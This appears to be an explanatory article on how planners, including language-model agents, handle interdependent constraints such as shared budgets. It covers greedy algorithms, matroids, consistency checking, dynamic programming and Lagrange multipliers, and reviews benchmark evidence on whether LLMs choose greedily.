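# Choosing plan elements one by one or together: how language-model planners handle interdependent constraints

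## What is the difference between choosing plan elements one by one and choosing them together?

Planning a trip, filling a shopping basket or drawing up a timetable means making several choices that have to fit together. A planner can make each choice separately, taking the flight that looks best and then the hotel that looks best, or compare whole combinations before deciding. The two methods often give the same plan. They differ when a limit such as a total budget covers several choices, because the option that looks best alone may leave too little for the others. The distinction now also matters for software, because companies and researchers build planning assistants on large language models, programs that generate text and can look up prices and availability.

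### One trip, four combinations

A traveller has $1,000 for a short trip that includes a museum visit. Flight A costs $180 plus $120 for a taxi into town. Flight B costs $240 plus $10 for a train into town. A hotel near the museum costs $690, and one further out costs $570 plus $30 for a transit pass. The museum ticket costs $40.

| Combination | Flight and transfer | Hotel and transit | Museum | Total | Within $1,000? |
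|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and near | $300 | $690 | $40 | $1,030 | No |
| B and near | $250 | $690 | $40 | $980 | Yes |
| A and far | $300 | $600 | $40 | $940 | Yes |
| B and far | $250 | $600 | $40 | $890 | Yes |

A planner that picks the cheapest flight, flight A, and then the nearest hotel ends up with the only combination that exceeds the budget, so changing either choice would fix the plan. Flight A is not part of the cheapest trip, because its fare is $60 lower but its transfers cost $110 more.

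Part of the problem is that the fare leaves out the cost of the taxi. A planner that compared full costs and wanted only the lowest price could choose each item separately and still find the $890 trip, so separate choice is sound under some conditions. But comparing full costs doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a traveller who prefers flight A for its departure time still cannot combine it with the near hotel, even knowing that the flight's full cost is $300.

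### Elements, options and constraints

The flight, the hotel and the museum ticket are the *elements* of this plan, and each has a list of *options*: two flights, two hotels, one ticket. Computer scientists treat this kind of task as a constraint satisfaction problem. The section *Constraint Satisfaction Problems* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines one as a set of variables, a domain of values for each variable, and a set of constraints. Here the elements are the variables and their options are the domains. If *f* is the full cost of the flight (300 or 250) and *h* is the full cost of the hotel (690 or 600), the budget constraint is *f* + *h* + 40 ≤ 1,000. *Joint constraint satisfaction* means finding a combination of options that meets all the constraints at once.

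A *local constraint* is a requirement that a single element can meet or break alone. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, gives the example of a three-star hotel with a washing machine, which a planner can check using only the hotel's record. A *global constraint*, such as a total budget, applies to several elements together. Two hotels can each fit within a $1,000 budget but exceed it together. Similarly, the cheapest items may not make the cheapest cart. If a coupon takes $50 off any cart above $300, a $310 cart costs $260, which is less than a $290 cart with no discount.

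Textbooks draw a similar distinction based on how many variables a constraint involves; *Constraint Networks* calls a constraint on a single variable "unary". Work on language models does not always follow this distinction. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) lists the budget as a global constraint but classifies the rule against visiting the same restaurant twice as local, although checking that rule requires seeing all the restaurants. It also lists as global the rule that every item must exist in the database, although a single invented hotel can break it. Scores for "global constraints" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

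Constraints also differ in whether they must hold. *Reasoning with Constraints*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes *hard constraints*, which specify which combinations are legal, from *soft constraints*, which express preferences. The $1,000 limit is a hard constraint, and a wish to stay near the museum is a soft one. A *feasible plan* breaks no hard constraint. The trip has three feasible plans, which can then be ranked by preference. A traveller who wants the lowest price should take flight B and the far hotel, while one who cares most about staying near the museum should take flight B and the near hotel. Neither should take flight A, although it has the cheapest ticket.

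Listing every combination in the table gives these answers. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a travel benchmark that requires the best feasible plan rather than just any feasible one, establishes its correct answers the same way. Its program lists the combinations in a database, discards those that break a hard constraint, and ranks the rest by what the user wants. This is difficult for larger plans because the number of combinations multiplies with each added element. Ten options for each of four elements give 10,000 plans. Constraint satisfaction is in general "NP-hard", as *Constraint Satisfaction* notes, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. A *solver* is a conventional program that searches systematically for a combination that meets formally stated constraints, usually without checking every combination.

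### Coupling, early commitment and backtracking

*Coupling* is the degree to which choosing one element changes which options remain for the others. Buying flight A and the museum ticket leaves $660, which is enough for only the far hotel, while choosing flight B instead leaves $710, which is enough for either hotel. A *constraint graph* is a diagram of these relations that joins two elements whenever some constraint involves both. Here, the budget joins all three elements.

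Coupling differs from *constraint count*, the number of constraints in a task. Requiring a hotel with a washing machine adds to the count but doesn't affect the choice of flight. A single budget constraint can couple the choices tightly or hardly at all, depending on the amount. At $1,050 every combination fits. At $950 the near hotel is too expensive whichever flight the traveller takes, so the choice of flight still doesn't affect the choice of hotel. At $1,000 the choice of flight determines whether the near hotel fits. The constraint graph is identical in all three cases because it shows only where choices may interact. Whether they do depends on the prices and the budget.

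When choices affect each other, the order in which they are made matters. *Early commitment* means fixing one element before working out how it affects later ones, such as booking a flight before looking at hotels. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) attributes the difficulty of a widely used travel benchmark to early commitment, which can leave no feasible way to complete a plan with shared budgets and rules against repetition across days.

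A planner can recover during the search by *backtracking*, which means returning to an earlier choice and changing it after it has led to a dead end. If the planner has chosen flight A and the near hotel, for a total of $1,030, it can replace the hotel (total $940) or go back one step further and replace the flight (total $980). If the traveller must stay near the museum, replacing the hotel doesn't help, so only a planner that reconsiders the flight will find the solution. A planner that can revise only its latest choice is therefore less capable than one that can return to the choice that caused the problem.

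### How a language-model agent makes a plan

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a procedure called the decoder selects one, the selected token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. This is called *autoregressive generation*. Earlier tokens stay in the text, but the model can overrule them later, for example by writing that it will take flight B after all.

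*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that can make plans towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents more plainly as typically being language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from the environment. A tool is a function outside the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there.

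*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another travel benchmark, shows this in its tool definitions, which it prints in full. One tool takes a departure city, a destination and a trip type and returns flights, ten by default, which the agent can sort by price or departure time. A separate tool returns hotels, sortable by price, rating or stars. Others cover attractions, rental cars and travel times, and a last one submits the finished plan. No tool returns a flight and a hotel together with their total price, so the agent has to combine the lists itself.

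A model can do so in *intermediate reasoning*, working text that it writes before its answer. For the trip above, that text could include the whole table. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write such text, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as generating and comparing multiple answers before giving a final one. Users can switch this *thinking on or off* in many models, which lets researchers test the same model with and without it.

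The training usually involves *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes its version as favouring the reasoning patterns and actions that lead to higher rewards. The behaviour that training encourages therefore depends on what the score measures. If the rule checks only whether the final plan fits the budget, a lucky guess at flight B and the far hotel gets the same reward as a careful comparison of all four combinations.

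### Three failures that look alike

Suppose an agent returns flight A and the near hotel. The user sees only a $1,030 plan, which at least three different failures could have produced.

The agent may have had *missing information*. If it never looked up the taxi price, the costs it knew about come to $180 + $690 + $40 = $910, and the plan seems to leave $90 to spare. Or it may have had every price, but the $1,000 limit from the user's first message no longer affected its choices, which is a *forgotten constraint*. Or it may have had the prices and applied the limit, but added up only the combination it had already built and not the other three, which is a *missing joint comparison*. An agent that makes this last mistake won't necessarily overspend, and may instead report that the budget is too small. In TREK, a refusal on budget grounds is correct only when no combination of real options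 fits, which an agent can't establish by adding up just one.

Zhang and colleagues sort one model's failures similarly, into information acquisition, local reasoning and global optimisation. Global optimisation failures are the most frequent. These categories do not match the three failures exactly. Ignoring a user demand counts as a local reasoning failure, while global optimisation failures include repeated restaurants, overlapping appointments and missed combinations of items and coupons. A single failed attempt can fall into several categories.

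There is direct evidence, though from 2024 models, that constraints have less influence on a plan as it grows. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blanked out parts of the input and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen plan changed. The user's request had less influence when plans had more steps or covered more days. Blanking out attributes such as the price of a selected item also made little difference, which suggests that the models were often not choosing on price at all. However, a constraint's weak influence on the output does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten it.

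*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) provides newer evidence from ordinary long conversations. In one case, Mistral Large 3 at turn 13 still included a required incident number in every response but broke a rule against bullet points in 63% of them. Gemma 4 31B followed the same rule throughout. A budget, like the bullet-point rule, limits what the model may do, but it would be a stretch to apply a result about formatting directly to spending.

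Arithmetic errors can produce the same symptom. *TravelEval* (2026) reports a plan with a stated total of 2,930 yuan against a budget of 3,000, but its itemised costs added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights alone.

The distinction matters because each failure needs a different fix. An agent that lacks the taxi fare needs to search again, and we can check its log to see whether it ever searched for the fare. If the agent lost track of the budget, repeating it just before the final answer should help. If the agent has all the prices and the limit in its context, adds the prices correctly, and still returns the $1,030 plan, it probably never compared the alternatives.

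### Other uses of the word "greedy"

A planner makes a *greedy choice* when it picks the option that looks best for one element without checking which options that leaves for the others. Researchers also use "greedy" for two other things.

*Greedy decoding* always selects the most probable next token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes that these choices are only locally optimal, since a less likely token may lead to a likely continuation. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding selects the first token and ends with a sequence of probability 0.18, though one of probability 0.36 was available. *Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that greedy decoding also doesn't go back to change earlier tokens.

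Greedy decoding resembles planning the trip one choice at a time, but it selects tokens rather than plan elements. A model using greedy decoding can write out all four combinations and pick the best, and a model that selects its tokens partly at random can still pick the cheapest flight without considering the rest of the trip. Qi and colleagues ran all their agents at temperature 0, which in principle amounts to greedy decoding, and the share of tasks that failed on budget still ranged from 5.3% for GPT-5.6 to more than half for Qwen3-Next-80B. Because the models shared this setting, the decoding rule cannot explain the gap between them.

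"Greedy" can also mean a failure to explore. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models a repeated game with ten buttons, each giving an uncertain reward, and 50 turns to collect as much reward as possible. The models settled early on the best button they had tried. Even the larger models tried only about 65% of the buttons. In this game, the player doesn't know what reward an untried button gives, but pressing one button doesn't reduce the reward available from another. The trip is difficult because the flight and the hotel draw on the same money, even if every price is known in advance.

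The two problems can still occur together. An agent that stops searching once it finds the near hotel has explored too little and has no second hotel to compare. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall on their benchmark to agents looking at too few options, so an apparent failure to compare combinations may result from collecting too few options.

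## When does choosing one element at a time give a valid plan?

A planner that chooses one element at a time can break a hard constraint, for example by pairing flight A with the near hotel, or it can produce a feasible plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. Research on constraint satisfaction deals mostly with the first failure, and research on optimisation with the second. Both fields have worked out conditions under which choosing one element at a time is safe. The elements can even share a constraint, if the planner carries the right information from one choice to the next.

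### Choices that share nothing

Choosing one element at a time works in the simplest case, where the elements are independent. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) call such a problem *separable* in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*. In a separable problem, the total score is a sum of scores, one for each element, and every constraint involves only one element. A planner can therefore find the best option for each element in any order, or all at once, and combine the results.

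A business traveller with a cap of $350 on flights and another of $700 on hotels has a separable problem. If there is instead a single cap of $1,050 for both, the problem is no longer separable. Boyd and colleagues call a constraint like this a *complicating constraint*, because the problem would split into independent parts without it. Preferences can complicate a problem too. If the traveller wants a hotel close to the restaurant but has not yet chosen either, neither can be scored on its own.

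### When taking the best option first is safe

A planner can solve some problems with shared constraints by taking the best option first. Suppose a company wants to connect four buildings, A to D, as cheaply as possible. The possible cables are AB for $1,000, BC for $2,000, AC for $3,000, CD for $4,000 and BD for $5,000. The company can go through the list from cheapest to most expensive, buying each cable unless it would close a loop. It buys AB and BC, skips AC because A and C are already connected, and buys CD. The total is $7,000, the lowest possible.

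These choices affect each other, since buying AB and BC rules out AC. But buying AB never prevents the company from reaching the lowest total cost. If a network connects all four buildings without AB, adding AB creates a loop, and removing one of the other cables in that loop keeps the buildings connected at no greater cost. The same argument works for each later purchase.

*Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971) describes the general rule. A *greedy algorithm* repeatedly takes the most valuable item that can still form part of a complete solution with the items already taken. A greedy choice as defined earlier doesn't include this check. On the trip, this algorithm would take the cheap flight, reject the near hotel and end up with a feasible plan, though not the cheapest one.

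The result is always the best possible when the permitted sets of items form a *matroid*, which requires two properties. Removing items from a permitted set must leave a permitted set. Within any group of items, all permitted sets that can't be extended with another item from the group must be the same size. The cables satisfy both properties, since every loop-free network connecting four buildings has exactly three cables, and a similar count holds for any smaller group of cables. A separable plan also satisfies both, because its only rule is to take one option per element.

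Schrijver's textbook chapter *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* gives the theorem, crediting Rado, Gale and Edmonds. If the permitted sets form a matroid, the greedy algorithm finds the best one whatever the items are worth. If they don't, the algorithm fails for some item values.

A limit on total weight or cost usually breaks the second property. Consider a bag that holds 10 units of weight and three items to put in it, a version of what computer scientists call the *knapsack problem*:

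| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Small 1 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Small 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

A planner that chooses by value per unit of weight takes the large item first. That leaves 4 units of room, which is too little for either small item, so the bag is worth 9. The two small items would have filled it exactly and been worth 14. Choosing by value alone leads to the same mistake. No other item fits with the large item or with the two small ones, so a bag with no room for another item can hold either one item or two. The greedy algorithm can still happen to choose correctly, as it would if the large item were worth 15.

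Rules that are easy to handle alone can also be hard to handle together. Edmonds gives the example of a route that visits every place once. Its links must form no loop, at most one may lead into each place, and at most one may lead out. Each rule alone defines a matroid. Edmonds has an efficient algorithm for any two matroids together, but an efficient general method for three would solve the travelling salesman problem, a well-known hard routing problem.

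### Checking ahead instead of going back

If the plan only has to be feasible, not optimal, the planner needs a different guarantee, which is that no choice will lead to a dead end. Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) gives a sufficient condition for this when each constraint involves two plan elements. The condition relates how densely the constraints connect the elements to how much checking the planner does before it starts choosing.

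The first of these is the *width*. When the planner chooses elements in a given order, each element shares constraints with some number of earlier elements. The largest such number is the width of that order, and the width of the constraint graph is the smallest width of any order. Elements connected in a chain have width 1, and three elements that all constrain each other have width 2.

The checking has levels, called levels of *consistency*. *Background*, part of the documentation for the constraint programming system ECLiPSe, defines the two most familiar ones. Under *arc consistency*, every option for one element has a compatible option at any other element that shares a constraint with it. Under *path consistency*, any compatible options for two elements leave a compatible option for any third element. In general, a problem is *k*-consistent if any compatible choices for *k* − 1 elements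 can be extended to any further element, and strongly *k*-consistent if this also holds for every smaller number. Arc consistency is the case *k* = 2, and path consistency adds the case *k* = 3.

Freuder's condition requires the level of strong consistency to be greater than the width. In an order of width 1, at most one earlier choice restricts the next element, and arc consistency guarantees an option compatible with that choice. At width 2, two earlier choices may restrict the next element, so the planner needs a guarantee that some option is compatible with both.

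For example, a visitor wants to see a museum, then have lunch, then take a boat trip. Each takes an hour and can start at 9, 10, 11 or 12. If the visitor books the museum for 11 and lunch for 12, no boat trip starts late enough. Changing lunch doesn't help, because no other lunch slot comes after the museum, so the visitor has to go back and change the museum booking.

Checking ahead avoids this. Lunch can't start at 9, because the museum visit has to come before it, or at 12, because the boat trip has to come after it. That leaves 10 or 11 for lunch, so the museum visit has to start at 9 or 10 and the boat trip at 11 or 12.

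| Activity | Start times at first | Start times after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10 |
| Lunch | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 11 |
| Boat trip | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 11, 12 |

The visitor can now choose the museum, lunch and the boat trip in that order without having to change an earlier choice. A museum visit at 10 leaves only lunch at 11 and the boat at 12, while a visit at 9 leaves more options. Some of the remaining times still conflict, so the visitor has to check each choice against the one before it.

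Arc consistency is not enough when the constraints form a triangle. Suppose three meetings must share two time slots, and no two may be at the same time. Any two meetings fit, so arc consistency removes nothing, but no slot is left for the third. The width is 2, and path consistency detects the problem because no compatible pair leaves a slot for the third meeting. Path consistency is "usually too expensive", according to ECLiPSe. It can also create constraints between elements that had none, which may increase the width and so require a still higher level of consistency. Chains and trees avoid this problem because they need only arc consistency, which deletes options without adding constraints.

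The condition doesn't cover a budget directly, because a budget involves every element. Suppose a plan has three elements, each with a $300 option and a $400 option, and a budget of $1,000. Any two options cost at most $800 together, so checking pairs against the budget doesn't rule out any options. But a planner that chooses the $400 option for the first two elements has only $200 left, which is too little for either option for the third.

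### Carrying the remaining money forward

A budget is still one of the easier constraints to handle, because earlier choices limit later ones only through how much money they spend. Two sets of choices that each leave $600 leave the same options for the rest of the plan, whatever the planner bought.

If the planner only needs a feasible plan, it can keep enough money in reserve for the cheapest option at every later element. In the $1,000 example, it first reserves $600 for the second and third elements, which leaves $400 for the first, enough for either option. If it takes the $400 option, it has $600 left and must reserve $300 for the third element, so it can only take the $300 option at the second. It then takes the $300 option at the third, for a total of exactly $1,000. This rule always produces a feasible plan if the budget is the only shared constraint and the cheapest options fit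 within it.

The rule also lets us apply Freuder's result to the budget. If we treat each step as a choice of both an option and the amount of money left afterwards, each step needs to agree only with the one before it, so the budget constraint becomes a chain of width 1.

Finding the best plan takes more work, because the planner doesn't know in advance how much each element deserves. *Dynamic programming* solves this by recording the best result for every possible amount of money, instead of settling on one amount early. Let *V*ᵢ(*b*) be the highest total value that the first *i* elements can reach with at most *b* units of money. If option *j* for element *i* costs *c*ᵢⱼ and has value *v*ᵢⱼ, then

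*V*ᵢ(*b*) = the maximum, over all options *j* with *c*ᵢⱼ ≤ *b*, of *v*ᵢⱼ + *V*ᵢ₋₁(*b* − *c*ᵢⱼ),

starting from *V*₀(*b*) = 0. If no combination fits, the planner marks that entry as impossible. The last entry, for all the elements and the whole budget, gives the best value, and tracing the calculation backwards gives the plan.

The knapsack example fits this form, with weight in place of money. Each item is an element with two options, to take it or leave it.

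| Best value so far | 0–4 units | 5 units | 6–9 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After considering the large item | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| After considering small item 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| After considering small item 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

After the second row, the large item still looks like the best use of a 10-unit bag. But the table also contains the lower value of 7 for a 5-unit bag, and adding the second small item to that result gives 14, using a combination that the greedy algorithm had discarded.

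With *n* elements, *m* options for each and a budget of *B* units, the method takes about *n* × *m* × *B* steps. For ten elements with ten options each and a budget of $1,000 counted in whole dollars, that is about 100,000 steps, compared with 10 billion possible combinations. Computer scientists call this task the *multiple-choice knapsack problem*. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) gives the same running time for the standard method, as the total number of options multiplied by the capacity.

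The problem is still NP-hard. The number of steps grows with the budget itself, not with the number of digits in it. Counting the same $1,000 in cents makes the table a hundred times longer. Adding a second shared limit, such as 50 hours of total time, makes the table about 50 times larger, because the planner needs an entry for every combination of money and hours. The table is still small for an ordinary trip or shopping basket. The method can also handle a discount that depends on the cart's total, since the planner can track the total before discounts and apply the discount at the end.

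### Putting a price on money

A planner can also choose each element without considering the other choices, by penalizing each option for its cost. It sets a penalty of *λ* points per dollar, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, and picks the option for each element with the highest value after subtracting *λ* times its cost. If *λ* is 0.05, for example, a hotel that costs $100 more has to be at least 5 points better.

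Hugh Everett published this method in 1963, and Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) set out its guarantee in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. No plan that costs the same or less has a higher value than the plan the priced choices produce. If one did, it would also have scored higher after subtracting the price of its money, and the planner would have picked it. So if the priced choices use the whole budget, they are the best plan for that budget. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but notes that it may not find a solution.

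Each element is chosen separately, but the price that guides these choices depends on the elements' combined spending. In the procedure that Boyd and colleagues describe, a coordinator announces a price, adds up what the elements would spend at that price, and then raises it if the total is over budget or lowers it if money is left. The elements are then chosen again at the new price, and the process repeats. Intermediate choices may exceed the budget.

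When the options are discrete, there may be no price that works. The bag shows why, with a price on each unit of weight:

| Price per unit | Items worth taking | Total weight | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1.4 and 1.5 | Large | 6 | 9 |
| Below 1.4 | All three | 16 | 23 |

As the price falls past 1.4, both small items become worth taking, and the total weight jumps from 6 to 16. At exactly 1.4 the planner could break the tie by taking just one of them, for a total weight of 11. No price produces a weight of 10, so none leads to the best plan, which is worth 14. Prices miss this plan because a mixture of neighbouring plans is worth more at the same weight. The large item plus four-fifths of a small one would weigh 10 and be worth 14.6, but the items cannot be divided. The difference of 0.6 is called a *duality gap*. The practical loss can be much larger,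 since the best plan that fits and that some price produces is worth only 9.

The method works better when there are many small choices. Brooks and Geoffrion expect good approximate solutions when the available plans lie close together near the best achievable trade-offs. Pawlewicz gives a more exact limit for the multiple-choice problem, where a suitable price, with ties broken to use the remaining budget, leaves less money unspent than the largest cost difference between two options for the same element. If that difference is $120, a plan with a hundred elements and a $50,000 budget leaves very little unspent. On a $1,000 trip with three elements, $120 could be the difference between two hotels, so I expect prices alone to be least reliable for small plans with a few expensive items.

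Repairing the priced plan can close the gap. Pawlewicz proves that some optimal plan differs from it at only a limited number of elements, so a dynamic programme can search the nearby changes instead of the whole budget. For the bag, the repair replaces the large item with the two small ones. The running time grows with *w*⁴, where *w* is the largest cost difference within an element. Zhou (2026) lowered this to roughly *w*³·⁵ in *On the Structure of (min, +) Convolution*. Vaughn (2026) lowered it again in *Simpler Algorithms for Knapsack, Subset Sum, and Min-Plus Convolution*, to roughly *w*³, or less when there are few elements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro developed the algorithms and proofs in Vaughn's paper under Vaughn's direction. These methods help most when the budget is very large compared with the differences between options. With *w* at 120, *w*⁴ is about 207 million, far more than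 the standard method needs for a $1,000 trip.

### Why schedules are harder

Schedules often require a planner to remember much more than one number. Suppose a visitor wants to see several sights in any order, and the travel time depends on where each journey starts and ends. To plan the rest of the day after seeing five sights, the visitor needs to know which five they were and where the last one is, as well as how many hours remain.

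A dynamic programme for this problem therefore needs an entry for each combination of a set of visited sights and a current location in that set. That comes to 5,120 entries for 10 sights, about 10.5 million for 20 and about 16 billion for 30. The budget table has about 1,000 entries per element, regardless of the number of elements.

A constraint graph doesn't show this difference. A budget connects every element to every other, and so does a rule that no two of *n* meetings may overlap. Both graphs have width *n* − 1, so Freuder's condition would require checking all *n* elements together, which amounts to solving the problem in advance. The planner can avoid this with a budget by tracking how much money is left. If meetings differ in length, participants and possible rooms, it may have to track which people and rooms are busy at which times.

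Prices also help less here. A planner can set a price for each hour of a room, but the travel time between two sights depends on both, so the planner can't tell how much time one visit adds without knowing the other.

Some schedules are easier than this. The museum, lunch and boat trip were easy to schedule because their order was fixed and each activity had to fit only with its neighbours. A limit on total visiting time, with no travel between visits, works like a budget. Scheduling is hard when many earlier choices restrict each later one in different ways. Checking whether a half-finished schedule can still be completed may then be as hard as building one from scratch, whereas for a budget it only requires adding up the cheapest remaining costs.

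## Do language models behave like greedy algorithms on optimisation problems?

Several failures can lead a model to choose flight A and the near hotel, so a bad plan alone doesn't show that the model chose greedily. To test for greedy choice, researchers need problems for which they know both the best answer and the answer a greedy rule would give. Classic optimisation problems work well because the prompt contains all the information needed and a program can compute both answers.

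### How to recognise a greedy strategy

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, print a small example of the travelling-salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With four cities there are only three round trips, if direction doesn't matter:

| Round trip | Length |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 5 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
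| 1, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 + 1 + 1 + 11 = 17 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 + 1 + 3 + 11 = 20 |

A common greedy rule is to go to the nearest unvisited city. Starting from city 1, the route goes to city 4, then to cities 2 and 3, which are close by, but the return to city 1 adds 11. The total distance is 17, when 13 was possible.

A model that follows the greedy rule should solve the problems the rule solves and fail on the others. When it fails, it should give the same wrong answer as the rule, which here is the route of length 17 rather than the one of length 20. Matching wrong answers are the best evidence, because any imperfect method does well on some problems and badly on others. A match can still happen by chance, though this is less likely on larger problems. This problem has only two wrong routes, so a model that guessed would match the greedy rule in half of its wrong answers.

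Researchers also have to choose which greedy rule to test for before looking at the answers, because with enough rules, almost any answer looks greedy. For example, a person packing a bag greedily could choose items by value, by weight or by value per unit of weight, and these rules often lead to different choices.

Asking the model how it reached its answer is not a reliable way to identify its method. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics*, had a commercial model write a program to steer a robot through a maze. The model described the program as backtracking when the robot got stuck, but it actually backtracked after every 200 moves, however well the search was going.

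### Classic problems in everyday wording

The most detailed comparison between language models and greedy rules uses EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), a dataset that Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller built. It covers three NP-hard problems: the knapsack problem, the travelling-salesman problem and graph colouring, which means colouring the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share one.

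Each problem comes in a textbook wording and three everyday ones. Graph colouring becomes, for example, a birthday split into several parties so that no one meets an ex, and the knapsack problem becomes a day of sightseeing in Paris with limited time. Inverted versions reverse a rule or the goal. In inverted colouring, two nodes must have different colours if they are *not* connected. The researchers changed the numbers or connections to match, so the inverted problem is exactly as hard as the original.

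They compared the models with three greedy rules. For colouring, the rule starts with the node that has the most neighbours and gives each node the first colour that none of its neighbours has. For the knapsack, it picks the items with the most value per unit of weight first, and for the travelling salesman, it always goes to the nearest unvisited city. All three rules always produce a valid answer, but not always the best one.

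EHOP-RANDOM contains 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 nodes or cities, or 4 to 24 items. EHOP-HARD contains only instances that these greedy rules do not solve optimally, 100 for colouring and 150 for each of the other problems. The table shows the percentage of textbook instances that each method solved optimally, first on the random set and then on the hard set. The three models without thinking were told to reason step by step.

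| Method | Colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 → 25.0 | 48.0 → 18.0 | 31.3 → 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7 → 7.0 | 37.3 → 10.7 | 25.3 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 34.7 → 6.0 | 29.3 → 26.0 | 27.3 → 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 77.3 → 62.0 | 28.7 → 23.3 | 14.7 → 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 100.0 → 98.0 | 62.7 → 48.7 | 34.7 → 32.0 |
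| Greedy rule | 98.0 → 0 | 75.3 → 0 | 30.7 → 0 |

These are models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Does the hard set reveal a greedy strategy?

The models without thinking did much worse on most of the hard problems. Duchnowski and colleagues take this as further evidence that they "primarily follow a greedy strategy". The results partly fit that description. If the random knapsack instances that the greedy rule missed were about as difficult for GPT-4o as those in EHOP-HARD, then GPT-4o solved roughly 58% of the instances that the rule solves and 18% of those it doesn't. For the travelling salesman, the same calculation gives 46% and 25%.

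But a model that followed the rule exactly would have scored 0% on the hard instances and 100% on the others, so each time GPT-4o solved a hard instance, it gave an answer the rule would not have given.

GPT-4o could have used a different greedy rule. Duchnowski and colleagues tried two on the hard set. Taking the most valuable items first solved 61.3% of the knapsack instances, and colouring the nodes in random order solved 45% of the graph-colouring instances. A score above zero therefore doesn't rule out greedy behaviour in general, but GPT-4o scored too far below both rules for its score to support that explanation. At most, the model was following some greedy rule and making many mistakes.

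Many of the mistakes could not have come from a greedy algorithm. On the random colouring problems, nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's wrong answers gave connected nodes the same colour, which the greedy rule never does. Its wrong travelling-salesman answers were nearly all valid routes that were too long, so these could have come from the nearest-city rule. Duchnowski and colleagues counted suboptimal and invalid answers, but they did not count how many answers matched the greedy one, which would have settled the question.

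One of their prompts also encouraged greedy behaviour by giving the model a worked example with greedy reasoning. Scores from that prompt are therefore hard to use as evidence of what models do by themselves. The results in the table come from prompts without this example.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that the greedy rules match or beat most of the models on all three problems. That shows how weak the models were, but two methods can score the same while solving different instances.

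DeepSeek-R1's results are much harder to explain by greedy choice. It solved 98% of colouring problems on which the greedy rule scores zero. In both sets of textbook travelling-salesman problems, every route it completed was the shortest one, and the rest of its responses contained no usable route. The researchers read 100 of its failed responses across the three problems and found that 93 had reached the length limit before settling on an answer. Unlike a greedy planner, which searches too little, R1 often tried as many solutions as it could and rechecked each step, which was more searching than the limit allowed.

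R1's knapsack failures probably have the same cause, although the scores don't show it. They all counted as valid but suboptimal in the textbook version, and as breaking the rules in the inverted version, where the bag has a minimum weight. That would happen if the scoring program treated a cut-off response as an empty bag, which is allowed in the textbook version but too light in the inverted one.

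### Hard problems and unfamiliar wording

EHOP's results have at least two other explanations. The simpler is that the hard set is hard for any imperfect method. If a network has many optimal colourings, a greedy rule is likely to find one, and so is a model that tries a few colourings at random. By removing the instances that the greedy rules solve, the researchers may have removed most of the easy ones. R1 also did worse on the hard knapsack problems, although it doesn't seem to have been choosing greedily. A fairer test would compare instances with the same size and number of optimal solutions, and vary only whether the greedy rule solves them.

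The difficulty seems to lie mostly in searching for a solution, at least for the knapsack problem. When GPT-4o only had to write the problem as code for a solver, it got 89.3% of the random instances right and 92% of the hard ones.

The other explanation is that the models recognise a familiar problem and repeat a solution method they saw in training. A fixed greedy rule gives the same answer however the problem is worded, but the models' answers changed with the wording. On inverted colouring in textbook wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 1.3%, and R1's from 100% to 38%. The inverted problem requires extra work, since the model has to find the pairs that are not listed as connected. The everyday versions require this too, yet R1 solved 77% to 87% of those, so it did worst when the wording was closest to the textbook problem it already knew.

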